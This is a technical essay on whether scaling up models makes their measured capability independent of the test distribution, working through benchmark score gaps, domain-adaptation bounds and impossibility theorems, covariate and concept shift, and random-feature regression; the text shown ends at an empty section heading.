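# Does scaling up a model make its measured capability independent of the test distribution?

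## Test scores as averages over a choice of questions

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers and companies use to compare artificial intelligence systems. Developers usually publish one number per benchmark, the share of items a system gets right. Readers then take that number as evidence for a broader claim, such as that the system can do mathematics or answer medical questions. We call such a claim a capability judgement.

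A system's test score depends on the choice of questions, so the same system can score differently on different tests. A model that is good at arithmetic and bad at geometry will score well on a test that is mostly arithmetic. Developers can raise most scores by making models bigger, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), more training data and more computation. This raises the question of whether a large enough model would get about the same score on any sensible test. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues asked a version of this question before today's language models existed. In the preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection of papers on what happens when data change after training, they asked whether "sufficiently rich models" might be unaffected by such changes.

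### From single questions to a score

Take one system and one question x. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get x right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Write r(x) for the chance that it fails, the per-item error. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) starts from much the same place: the score on a question is a fixed mean plus random noise, and the questions themselves are a random draw from a large imaginary pool, a "super-population". The evaluation distribution P gives the probability p(x) with which each kind of question turns up on the test. The expected error rate is

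R(P) = Σ p(x) · r(x)

and accuracy is one minus that. The values of r belong to the system. The values of p were somebody's decision.

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that nearly all current AI testers follow classical test theory, an early twentieth-century model of exam scores, usually without saying so. That theory defines ability as the average above, so a model has no definite capability until someone has fixed P. They also describe alternatives, including item response theory, which many standardised exams use. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of success rises with θ − b. If one number θ governed every answer, an examiner could estimate the same ability from easy or hard questions, and the system with the higher θ would be more likely to succeed on every question. The average score would still depend on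 the mix of questions. But these theories treat mistakes as random noise, and Jo and Wilson cite a good deal of evidence that the mistakes of AI systems shift systematically with phrasing, formatting and context. An evaluator who wants a measure of capability that doesn't depend on P therefore has to defend a fairly strong assumption about how the system fails.

Now let people use the system on their own questions, which follow a use distribution Q with probabilities q(x). The error rate in use is Σ q(x) · r(x), and subtraction gives

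R(Q) − R(P) = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) · r(x)

Suppose that every kind of question that occurs in use also occurs somewhere on the test. Then each kind has a weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which is 2 if users ask such questions twice as often as the examiner did. The average of w under P is 1, because the q(x) sum to 1. So the right-hand side equals the average of w·r minus the average of w times the average of r, and that is the definition of a covariance:

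R(Q) − R(P) = covariance of w and r under P

A system does worse in use than on the test when it tends to fail the questions that users ask more often than the examiner does. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper about organisations that use public benchmarks to choose AI systems, calls this an exposure effect: losses in deployment exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses most are those the system handles worst. Under the formula, "most" has to mean more than on the benchmark. If a task fills half of a firm's day and also half of the test, it does not make the test a worse forecast of use, however badly the system does it.

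*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a companion paper, illustrates the same effect with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages over spans gets 5 metres. A pedestrian spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. The averages differ only because the engineer's counts every span equally, while the pedestrian's weights each span by its length.

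How large can the difference get? Define the total variation distance between P and Q as half the sum of |q(x) − p(x)|. This is the share of probability that would have to move from some kinds of question to others to turn P into Q. At worst, all of it moves from the kind with the lowest error to the kind with the highest. Hence

|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ (total variation distance) × (largest r − smallest r)

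For the bridge, the long spans go from 50% of the count to 80%, so 30% of the probability moves across a spread of 6 metres. That makes 1.8 metres, which is exactly the difference between 5 and 6.8. (With only two kinds of item the bound is always exact.)

The gap is therefore zero for every possible Q only if r is the same for all questions. If r differs between two kinds of question, a Q that shifts weight from one to the other will produce a gap. A system that never fails meets the condition, but so does one that guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions, since it fails 75% of the time whichever questions are chosen. So independence from the test distribution is not by itself a sign of competence, and as a model improves from pure guessing, a gap may well appear before it closes.

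A low average error can also hide a high error on rare kinds of question. If a system always fails one kind of question that makes up 1% of a test and answers everything else correctly, it scores 99%. In general, the error on a kind of question x can be as high as R(P)/p(x), the average error divided by that kind's share of the test, so the average limits the error least on the rarest kinds.

The same model's score on a real benchmark can change when the mix of questions changes. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) sorted the questions of each of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into clusters and measured how evenly a model's performance spreads over them, using an index from 0 to 1 that they call Harmony. They then removed questions that were too similar to others, which reduces the overrepresented clusters. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no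 questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, often by a statistically significant amount. Some of this difference may come from how many questions were removed, since their formula removes a larger share from uneven benchmarks (up to half, against a minimum of 5%), though they list the pruning rate among the confounders they examined.

### A larger model that is both less and more sensitive

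Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of common questions and 60% of rare ones, while a larger model answers 99% and 80%. The test is 90% common questions and 10% rare ones, but in use the two are equally frequent. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common questions | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy on rare questions | 60% | 80% |
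| Score on the 90/10 test | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Accuracy in 50/50 use | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| Absolute gap | 14.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Error in use ÷ error on the test | about 2.6 | about 3.6 |

The larger model is clearly less sensitive to the choice of questions as measured by the absolute gap, which is the difference between the two error rates in percentage points. Changing the questions moves 40 per cent of the probability for both models, but the spread between common and rare questions is 35 points for the smaller model and 19 for the larger.

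The relative gap, the ratio of the error rate in use to the error rate on the test, grows instead. The smaller model fails 22.5% of the time in use and 8.5% on the test, a ratio of about 2.6. The larger model fails 10.5% and 2.9% of the time, a ratio of about 3.6. The larger model's error rate is a fifth of the smaller model's on common questions but half on rare ones, so rare questions make up a larger share of its errors, and the test underweights them. If both error rates had fallen by the same factor, the ratio would have stayed the same and the absolute gap would have shrunk by that factor. With these two mixes, the ratio cannot exceed 5, which is the weight w of a rare question (50% of use over 10% of the test).

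Whether the absolute or the relative gap matters more depends on the purpose. A firm that wants to know how many unforeseen mistakes it will meet per thousand questions cares about the absolute gap, which falls from 140 to 76 in the example. A firm that has hired just enough staff to fix the number of errors implied by the benchmark cares about the relative gap, because it will face 3.6 times as many errors as it planned for, up from 2.6 times. The relative gap also depends on whether one compares errors or accuracies. In the same example, the ratio of test accuracy to accuracy in use falls from about 1.18 to 1.08, so comparing accuracies shows a shrinking relative gap, while comparing errors shows a growing one. "Relative gap" here always means the ratio of error rates.

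The larger model scores higher than the smaller one on both kinds of question, so it ranks higher under every possible mix, even though both models' scores change a lot with the mix. Suppose a third model gets 96% of common questions and 90% of rare ones. It scores below the larger model on the 90/10 test, 95.4% to 97.1%, but above it in 50/50 use, 93.0% to 89.5%. The order flips once rare questions make up more than about 23% of the total. Such a reversal can happen only if each model is better on one kind of question. Where bigger models are better at everything, two benchmarks can rank a hundred systems in exactly the same order and still give very different failure rates for any one of them.

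A longer test does not help with any of this. If the 90/10 test has 1,000 questions, the smaller model's score of 91.5% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends reporting the standard error beside the score, which is good practice. But the standard error indicates how far the score is likely to be from the average over the examiner's pool of questions, and the 14-point gap arises because users draw from a different pool. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the standard error without reducing that gap.

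Counting each test item by its weight w, a method called importance weighting, does help. Readers can calculate the 77.5% from the smaller model's scores of 95% and 60% on the two kinds of question, without running a new test. Gans therefore advises providers to publish performance by category of task, so that organisations can reweight it for their own use. However, only about 100 of the 1,000 questions are rare ones, and they now supply half of the estimate, so its standard error rises to about 2.5 points. The categories also have to be narrow enough that the mix of questions inside each one hardly matters, and weighting cannot correct for a kind of question that the test leaves out.

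### What grows when a model is scaled up

"Scale", like "sensitivity", can mean several things. It can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute, which is the total amount of arithmetic used in training and grows with the other two. A theorist can sometimes treat them as one quantity, as Gans does by letting a single density of known points stand for all three. Doing so is risky when interpreting evidence, because more parameters let a model store and combine more of what is in its data, while more data can also change which questions are rare in training.

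The Harmony measurements show how much the choice of questions can matter. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Harmony, which measures how evenly a model performs across clusters of questions, to compare 36 models from five families. Models with more parameters performed more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families but less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families. The researchers also followed two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, through training. As the models trained on more text, Harmony dipped at first and then rose steadily, while overall accuracy changed only slightly.

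None of this settles whether the absolute gap shrinks. Harmony measures how far each cluster's accuracy lies from the model's average, in units of that model's typical deviation (above a small floor). If every cluster's accuracy moved halfway towards the average, the spread in the bound above would halve, but Harmony would stay roughly the same. So a larger Qwen model can have both lower Harmony and a smaller absolute gap. The clusters also differ from model to model, because the method groups questions by how similarly each model responds to them. The Harmony paper describes the trends as empirical and leaves their causes open.

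### Changes in the mix and changes in the answers

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) deals with samples, such as surveys, whose inputs are distributed differently from the population's. If no setting of the statistical model can express the true relationship, the best fit with plenty of data comes from weighting each observation by its input's density in the population divided by that input's density in the sample. This ratio is the weight w, applied to training examples instead of test items. If the model can express the true relationship, unweighted fitting is already optimal in the limit of large samples.

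In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the field's inconsistent vocabulary. They define dataset shift as any difference between training and test in the joint distribution of inputs and right answers, and they sort the cases by what stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. In the opening chapter of the 2009 collection, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people have each habit, but not the risk that goes with it. Under label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the proportions of the answers change while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. In an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but its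 symptoms don't change. Under concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, an election can change the answer to "Who is the prime minister?"

Storkey also describes source component shift, in which data come from several sources whose proportions change, as when a retailer starts buying more of a product from one factory than from another. Storkey suspects this may be the most common kind of shift. The example with common and rare questions is closest to this kind.

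The formula for the score difference holds r(x) fixed, so it applies when only the mix of questions changes. It fails under concept shift, where the answer key changes and r(x) changes with it. A model that always gives the old answer to a question will now get it wrong, and adding parameters will not help unless the model's input or training data reveals the change.

Storkey argues that covariate shift makes no difference to a model that has the true relationship between input and answer, just as a person's risk of cancer, given their habits, does not depend on how many other people smoke. Despite this argument and Shimodaira's result, a sufficiently large model's score can still depend on the test distribution, because only its predictions stay the same. In an example of covariate shift from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, an input x has the label 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)) and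 otherwise the label 0. In training, the inputs cluster around −2 and 2; later they cluster around −1 and 1. A classifier that uses the exact formula is still wrong half the time at x = 0, where both labels are equally likely, and less than 1% of the time at x = 1. Moving the clusters inwards puts more cases near zero, so the error rate rises even though the classifier is already as accurate as possible at every x. Increasing a model's size can at best reduce r(x) to a minimum set by the question itself, and that minimum may vary from question to question.

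Moreno-Torres and colleagues also use "test" differently, to mean the environment in which people will deploy the classifier. They compare training data directly with use, as do many of the formal guarantees that learning theorists have since derived. Judging capability from a benchmark adds a third distribution, the benchmark's own, which may resemble neither. If a firm wants a model to sort insurance claims and picks one by its score on competition mathematics, how well the training data covered insurance claims affects how often the model will fail at them. But how informative the score is about that failure rate depends on the distance between the mathematics test and the claims, which does not depend on the training data. In the bound above, a bigger model or training set can change only the spread of r, not the total variation distance between benchmark and use, which the benchmark's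 builders and the firm determine.

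## Guarantees and impossibility results from domain-adaptation theory

Learning theorists call the study of distribution changes domain adaptation. A learner gets labelled examples from a source distribution and is tested on a different target distribution. A typical case is a spam filter trained on one person's mail and then used on someone else's. Most of the theory concerns how badly a learner can do on the target, given how well it does on the source.

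### The bound and its proof

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for yes/no classification. Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of functions that a given kind of model can represent. (For a neural network, each setting of the weights gives one function.) Write R_S(h) for the error rate of a function h on the source and R_T(h) for its error rate on the target. Then for every h in H

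R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single function in H achieves. The function that achieves it is h\*. If λ is large, no function in H does well on both distributions, so we can't expect training on the source to find one.

The middle term contains the HΔH-divergence, d. Any two functions in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs of functions in H, so ½ d is the largest difference.

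The proof takes three steps. Write R_T(h, h\*) for the share of target inputs on which h and h\* disagree.

1. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. So R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h\*) + R_T(h, h\*).
2. By the definition of the divergence, the disagreement rate changes by at most ½ d between the two distributions. So R_T(h, h\*) ≤ R_S(h, h\*) + ½ d.
3. Wherever h and h\* disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong. So R_S(h, h\*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h\*).

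Chaining these together leaves R_S(h) + ½ d plus the two errors of h\*, which sum to λ.

The argument also holds with source and target swapped, so the absolute gap between the two error rates is at most ½ d + λ. The relative gap has no such limit, because R_S(h) can be close to zero while the other two terms are not. The bound guarantees the same ranking of two classifiers on source and target only if their source errors differ by more than d + 2λ. With source errors of 5% and 8%, d + 2λ would have to be under 3 percentage points.

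The simpler bound for a single system, total variation distance times the spread of per-item error, requires knowing that system's errors. This bound covers every function in the class at once, and researchers can estimate the divergence from raw inputs because it involves no labels. But λ depends on the correct labels in the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would hardly need to adapt a source classifier. The problem is common. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the known learning bounds and marks about two thirds of the entries as containing a term that nobody can estimate.

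### What a larger class does to each term

Suppose a larger function class contains a smaller one, as when a network gains units and can still do everything it did before. The lowest achievable source error and λ are both minimums over the class, so moving to the larger class can only lower them or leave them unchanged. The divergence is a maximum over pairs of functions in the class, so it can only rise or stay the same.

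Half the divergence, ½ d, is at most the total variation distance between the source and target input distributions, and it equals that distance when the class can pick out any region of the input space. If the class is rich enough to separate source inputs from target inputs almost perfectly, ½ d is close to 1, and the bound then permits a target error of 100%.

Estimating the divergence also gets harder. The theorem for finite samples adds a term

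4 √( (2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, and v is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures capacity: it is the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible assignment of yes and no. Ben-David and colleagues ran experiments on Amazon reviews with a linear classifier of 1,600 word features, for which v is 1,601, and had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per type of product. With m = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, the extra term comes to about 9, which is to say an error rate of 900%. Getting it down to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each type, and this for a linear model. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels for every review in both samples is worse still. It can separate the samples perfectly even if they came from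 the same distribution, so the estimated divergence is always at its maximum.

A larger bound does not imply that larger models have larger gaps. A guarantee that the error will not exceed 130%, for example, holds even for a perfect model. The proof needs to limit only how much the disagreement between two particular functions, h and h\*, changes from source to target, but the bound uses the worst pair in the whole class. Enlarging the class adds pairs that no training run would produce, and these can raise the bound without changing the trained model. Zhao (2026) makes the related point in *From Approximation to Emergence* that bounds holding for all functions in a class at once may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

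In the Amazon experiments, researchers used classifiers trained partly on reviews of other products to judge clothing reviews as positive or negative. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, so the approximate bound was too loose to rule out performance no better than random guessing. The researchers warn against treating its values as estimates of the true error. Still, source products further from clothing gave higher error on clothing. Across many existing models, scores on two tests are also much more closely related than a bound like this requires.

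### A tiny divergence and a total failure

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, without further assumptions, even a smarter learner needs both terms. Its simplest example uses numbers between 0 and 1 and a class of threshold functions, each of which outputs 1 below some cut-off t and 0 from t upwards.

The source and target both consist of multiples of a small step ξ. The source contains the odd multiples, all equally likely and all with the right answer 0. The target contains the even multiples, starting from 0, all with the right answer 1. With ξ = 2/23, each has six points, and the two sets alternate along the line. This is covariate shift, since no input has two different right answers.

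Two threshold functions disagree on a stretch of the line. Since the points alternate, any stretch contains at most one more target point than source points, or the reverse. So the shares differ by at most 1/6, and the divergence is 1/3. The finer the step, the smaller this gets. But a learner that sees only zeros will put its threshold at or near the bottom, and then it answers 0 nearly everywhere. Its source error is zero. It gets at best one of the six target points right, for an error of at least 5/6. (The paper states the divergence as ξ and the error as at least 1 − ξ. Counting the points gives roughly 4ξ and 1 − 2ξ, which approach the same limits of 0 and 1.)

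The bound is tight here. The joint error λ is 5/6 and half the divergence is 1/6. Their sum is 1, which equals the target error of the function that always answers 0.

If the class gains one more function, the correct one, which answers 1 on even multiples and 0 on odd ones, the joint error drops from 5/6 to zero. But the new function disagrees with "always 0" on exactly the target points, so half the divergence rises from 1/6 to 1, and the bound is still 1. The extra capacity doesn't help the learner find the correct function, because it and "always 0" both have zero source error and nothing in the source data favours one over the other.

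The general theorem extends this to all learners. For any chosen divergence, however small, there are source and target input distributions at least that close on which every learner can fail. For any learner, given any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, some labelling rule consistent with covariate shift makes its target error at least 50% with probability at least one half. The proof uses two rules that agree on every source input and give opposite answers on every target input. The learner receives the same data under both, and whatever function it outputs, its target errors under the two rules sum to 1. The class used to measure the divergence must be small compared with the set of possible inputs, but the learner may output any function, so the result holds however large the model is.

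A companion theorem shows that covariate shift with a small λ is also not enough if the divergence is large. The bound guarantees that small divergence and small λ are sufficient together.

Both theorems are worst-case results. They show that the learner fails on some rule, and the rule in the example flips its answer at every step along the line. Most questions people care about do not follow such a rule, and the paper acknowledges that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. The theorems rule out a guarantee based on covariate shift plus only a small divergence or only a small λ. If a large model does well on unfamiliar inputs, that is because the task has some further regularity and the training procedure happens to favour functions that share it.

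The example also depends on the source and target never overlapping. In the 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Matthias Hein argues that where the target has probability and the source has none, useful predictions need further assumptions about how the data arose. According to the impossibility paper, giving every missing point a very small source probability doesn't change the phenomenon. This is clearly right for the threshold class, since the best threshold hardly moves, but for the enlarged class it is right only up to a certain amount of data. If even multiples make up one source example in a million, a learner that keeps collecting data will eventually see them all and pick the correct function. So when the source and target overlap, a learner with both enough capacity and enough data can succeed on the target, though neither is sufficient alone.

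### What labelled target examples change

With a single labelled target point, a learner could determine which of the two rules in the proof it was facing. More generally, Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that minimises a weighted sum of its training errors, with weight α on the target examples and 1 − α on the source examples. Their bound for this learner multiplies the divergence and λ by 1 − α, so both terms vanish at α = 1, leaving the ordinary guarantee for learning from target data alone.

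The best α depends on how much data there is of each kind. Let A be the sum of half the estimated divergence, its sampling error and λ. Once the learner has about v/A² labelled target examples, the bound is lowest at α = 1, which means the learner should ignore the source data, even if there is an infinite amount of it. With v = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values chosen to resemble the review data, this happens at about 3,130 target examples. It happens because data from a source at some distance from the target can reduce the error only to a certain level, and target data can reduce it further.

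For a class with ten times the VC dimension and the same A, the switch would come at ten times as many examples, about 31,300, so a larger model would keep benefiting from source data for longer. But A would not stay the same, because a larger class tends to raise the divergence and lower λ, and the theorem does not determine which effect is stronger.

### When plain training on the source is enough

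The outlook is much better under covariate shift if the model is well-specified, meaning that the model class contains the true relationship between inputs and answers. The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains why covariate shift does not change which parameters are best. At each input, the true parameters have the lowest expected log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer). Other parameters do worse by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Since this holds at every input, it also holds for any average over inputs, so the true parameters are best on the source, the target and any other distribution of inputs.

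That leaves the question of how fast a learner gets there. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that with n source examples the excess loss on the target, meaning the loss above that of the true parameters, falls roughly as

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply the expected loss on the source and target rises as the parameters move away from their true values in different directions. Where I_S is large, source data determine the parameters precisely, and the estimation errors have a spread of about I_S⁻¹/n. Where I_T is large, errors in the parameters raise the target loss sharply. Multiplying this spread by I_T and taking the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the excess loss over all directions. With one parameter β and the model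 y = βx plus noise, I_S is the average of x² on the source and I_T is its average on the target. If target inputs are three times as large as source inputs, the excess loss is nine times as large on the target as on the source.

Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that no method that learns from the source examples can beat maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Unlike many earlier results, theirs doesn't assume a limit on how much more common an input can be in the target than in the source.

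The formula separates the absolute gap from the relative one rather neatly. Take their example of linear regression with d parameters, where source inputs centre on zero with variance 1 in each direction, and target inputs centre on a point α with variance σ². The trace is ‖α‖² + σ²d. With 100 parameters and σ = 1, it is 100 if there is no shift and 1,000 if the centre moves by a distance of 30. More data shrink both excess losses in proportion to 1/n, so the difference between them goes to zero. But the shifted one remains ten times the other at every sample size to which the formula applies. (The sample size that the theorem requires also grows with the shift, up to the order of d³.)

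The relative gap can even grow for more flexible models. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) analyses a method that trains on source labels and then uses its own predictions as labels for target inputs. The paper expresses the shift as an effective sample size, the number of source examples that are useful for the target. If the source covers every direction of variation in the target to within a factor B, n source examples have an effective size of at least n/B. If the target varies a lot in directions where the source hardly varies, the effective size can be as small as √n, which is 100 for 10,000 source examples.

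In one of the paper's settings, the error falls in proportion to the effective sample size raised to the power −2/3. If the same exponent applies in the hard case, and we ignore constants and errors in the predicted labels, going from 10,000 to a million examples would reduce the error on unshifted data from 0.0022 to 0.0001 and the error on shifted data from 0.046 to 0.01. The absolute gap would shrink to less than a quarter of its original size, but the ratio of shifted to unshifted error would rise from about 22 to 100.

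Ge and colleagues argue that their assumptions fit modern practice because very large models can express almost anything and are therefore approximately well-specified. This is plausible as a claim about what such models can represent, but the theorem also requires I_S to be invertible, meaning that the source data must carry some information about every direction in parameter space. Ge and colleagues list invertibility among the conditions that future work should relax. When a network has more parameters than the data can determine, moving the parameters in some directions changes no source prediction. If moving in one of those directions changes target predictions, the trace is infinite and the guarantee is lost. The same problem arose with the alternating points, where source data carried no information about the answers on even multiples.

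### Models that cannot express the truth

Shimodaira's result about misspecified models, those that cannot express the true relationship, is the classic counterpart. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) mentions linear models of a quadratic relationship as an example. Suppose, for illustration, that y = x², with source inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and target inputs from 1 to 2. The best straight line on the source is x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 0.0056. The same line has an error of 1.34 on the target, about 240 times as much, although a different line would have an error of only 0.0056 there. More source data brings the fitted line closer to x − 1/6, so the target error stays near 1.34.

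Whether extra capacity helps depends on the kind of capacity added. Adding one parameter, for a quadratic term, removes the problem, because the enlarged class contains the true function and noiseless source data determine it even though no source input lies above 1. Adding another parameter, for a term that is zero up to x = 1 and rises after that, brings the problem back, because source data cannot determine that parameter.

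If source and target overlap, another remedy is to weight the training examples to match the target, as Shimodaira proposed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* shows with two examples that this can help or hurt. In the first, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the right answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere, and the target is the stretch from 0.9 to 1. The best threshold function on the source predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it is wrong on 10% of the source and all of the target. Weighting moves the threshold to 1 and reduces the target error to zero. The second example is the same except that the right answers in the target are all 0, so the unweighted classifier is perfect on the target and the weighted one is always wrong. The labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to determine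 whether weighting will help.

In the first of these cases, a larger class would also have worked. Suppose the model may answer 0 on any one interval and 1 elsewhere. With enough source data, it learns the interval from 0.7 to 0.9, and its source and target errors both go to zero without any weighting. The relative gap between them persists as they shrink. For example, if the model puts the upper end at 0.901, it is wrong on 0.1% of the source and 1% of the target.

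Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, report that critics of weighting had proposed always using a very flexible model. They reply that an overly complex model has huge variance, meaning that its predictions depend heavily on which examples happened to be in the training set. The model must therefore be complex enough but not too complex, and the usual way of choosing one, by its error on held-out source data, is misleading under covariate shift. Their argument about variance is weaker now, because enormous networks work far better in practice than the classical account of variance would suggest.

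Gogolashvili and colleagues study kernel ridge regression, which covers both simple and extremely flexible models depending on the choice of a similarity function called the kernel. As data accumulate, the unweighted method converges to the best approximation for the source inputs. If the model class contains the true function, that approximation is also the best for the target inputs. If not, the best approximations for source and target generally differ, however flexible the class. Even a very flexible class can exclude the true function; a class of smooth functions, for example, doesn't contain a function with a jump. They add that greater capacity brings a misspecified model closer to the well-specified case and so makes it more robust. They also cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a deep network early in training but stopped mattering once the network had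 separated the two classes in the data.

### When the right answers change

Under concept shift, training on source data can increase a model's error on the target. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) analyses a linear model that can represent the true source relationship and whose regularization (a penalty on large coefficients) is optimal for the source. Between training and testing, the length of the true coefficient vector changes by a factor κ and its direction changes by an angle θ.

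Suppose that all inputs vary equally and independently, and measure error in units of the squared length of the original coefficients. Let κ be the length of the target coefficients relative to the original ones, and θ the angle between the two. With no training data, the model predicts zero everywhere and its target error is κ². With infinite data, its target error is 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ². If the length stays the same and cos θ is 0.9, more data reduce the target error from 1 to 0.2, but no further. The source error goes to zero, so the ratio of target error to source error grows without limit. If cos θ is 0.25, more data raise the target error from 1 to 1.5. More data change from helping to hurting when κ cos θ falls below ½, whatever the level of noise. Small transformers trained to do linear regression from examples in their input behaved similarly, with too many examples making their predictions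 worse under a strong shift.

Not every change of this type matters for yes/no decisions. Hein studies training sets whose collectors picked cases partly by their answer, so the proportions of yes and no at a given input differ between training and use. The best decision at an input changes only if this selection flips the majority answer. Suppose that, at any given input, the collectors' rates of including yes and no cases differed by a ratio of at most 55 to 45. Suppose also that only 5% of the cases met in use have inputs for which between 45% and 55% of the training answers are yes. Hein's bound then limits the extra error in use to half a percentage point.

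### Conditions for closing the gap

A learner's excess error on the target is therefore guaranteed to vanish as the model grows if the best answer to each input is the same in the source and target, the model class comes to contain the true function, and the source data determine that function wherever the target has probability. Training must also find that function, with data growing fast enough relative to capacity. Adding parameters helps meet the second condition. The third depends on what the data contain and on any structure that lets answers in one region determine answers in another.

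These conditions concern the gap between training and use, so for two tests, such as a benchmark P and a firm's own questions Q, they must hold for each test separately. If the model's excess loss vanishes on both, any remaining difference between the tests comes from questions without one definite answer. In the well-specified case, the ratio of excess loss on Q to excess loss on P approaches Tr(I_Q I_S⁻¹) / Tr(I_P I_S⁻¹). This limit does not depend on the number of training examples, so collecting more data of the same kind does not change it. Changing which data go into training would change I_S and therefore the ratio.

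## Mathematical models of what size does to the gap between tests

Domain-adaptation theory bounds how large the gap between two tests can get. To calculate the gap itself, theorists choose one kind of data and one kind of model, both simple enough that the error on each test can be written as a formula, and then vary the model's size. Their results disagree, mostly because they make different assumptions about the data.

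### Wide networks with random features

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies a network with one hidden layer. The weights into the hidden layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights out of it. This makes the network a linear regression on random features, which is simple enough to solve, and the number of hidden units still measures its size.

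The inputs are Gaussian vectors that vary a lot in some directions and little in others. The shifted test changes how much they vary in each direction. The correct label is the same linear function of the input in both cases, so this is covariate shift. The training labels contain noise. The numbers of input dimensions, training examples and hidden units all go to infinity in fixed proportions. The overparameterization ratio, c, is the number of hidden units divided by the number of training examples. Above c = 1, the network can fit every training label exactly, including the noise.

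In the paper, one shift is harder than another if it puts relatively more of the test's variation into directions where the training inputs vary little. The proposition about the gap is that if one test is harder than another, the error on the harder test minus the error on the easier one never increases as c grows. This holds if c exceeds 1, training puts no penalty on large weights, and the overall scale of the inputs meets a condition. That condition is met automatically if the total variance is the same in training and on both tests.

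This does not mean that the gap goes to zero. With equal scales, the paper's formula for the error on a test has the form

error = F + V/(c − 1)

where F and V depend on the test distribution, the amount of data and the noise, but not on the number of hidden units. The second term is huge when c is just above 1 and dies away as the network widens. The first term stays, so for a fixed amount of data the gap falls to the difference between the two values of F.

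For example, suppose there are twice as many training examples as input dimensions, the noise has variance 0.1, and the hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In training, a third of the directions have variance 2 and the rest have variance ½. On the shifted test, these variances are ⅓ and 4/3. In units where always predicting zero has an error of 1, the formula gives these values:

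| Hidden units per training example | Unshifted error | Shifted error | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.572 | 0.160 | 1.39 |
| 11 | 0.139 | 0.236 | 0.096 | 1.69 |
| No limit | 0.109 | 0.198 | 0.089 | 1.82 |

Widening the network nearly halves the absolute gap between the two test errors but increases the relative gap. More data would lower the error that remains however wide the network is. If the number of examples per input dimension grows without limit, and the network widens even faster, both errors go to zero and their ratio approaches 1.83. The trace formula of Ge and colleagues gives the same ratio.

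According to a second proposition, as c varies above 1, the shifted error is a straight-line function of the unshifted error, with a slope of at least 1 if the shift is hard (1.23 in the example). Because the slope is positive, networks of different widths rank in the same order on both tests.

Like the trace formula, these results require the training inputs to vary at least a little in every direction. They also require the shift to make directions only harder or only easier. Many shifts do both, and Tripuraneni and colleagues construct pairs of such shifts for which the network's width determines which one does more damage. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a paper on random-feature models in financial forecasting, counts only two earlier articles that examined this kind of network on shifted data. It adds that changes in the relation between inputs and answers matter at least as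 much as covariate shift.

### Memorised noise under a shift

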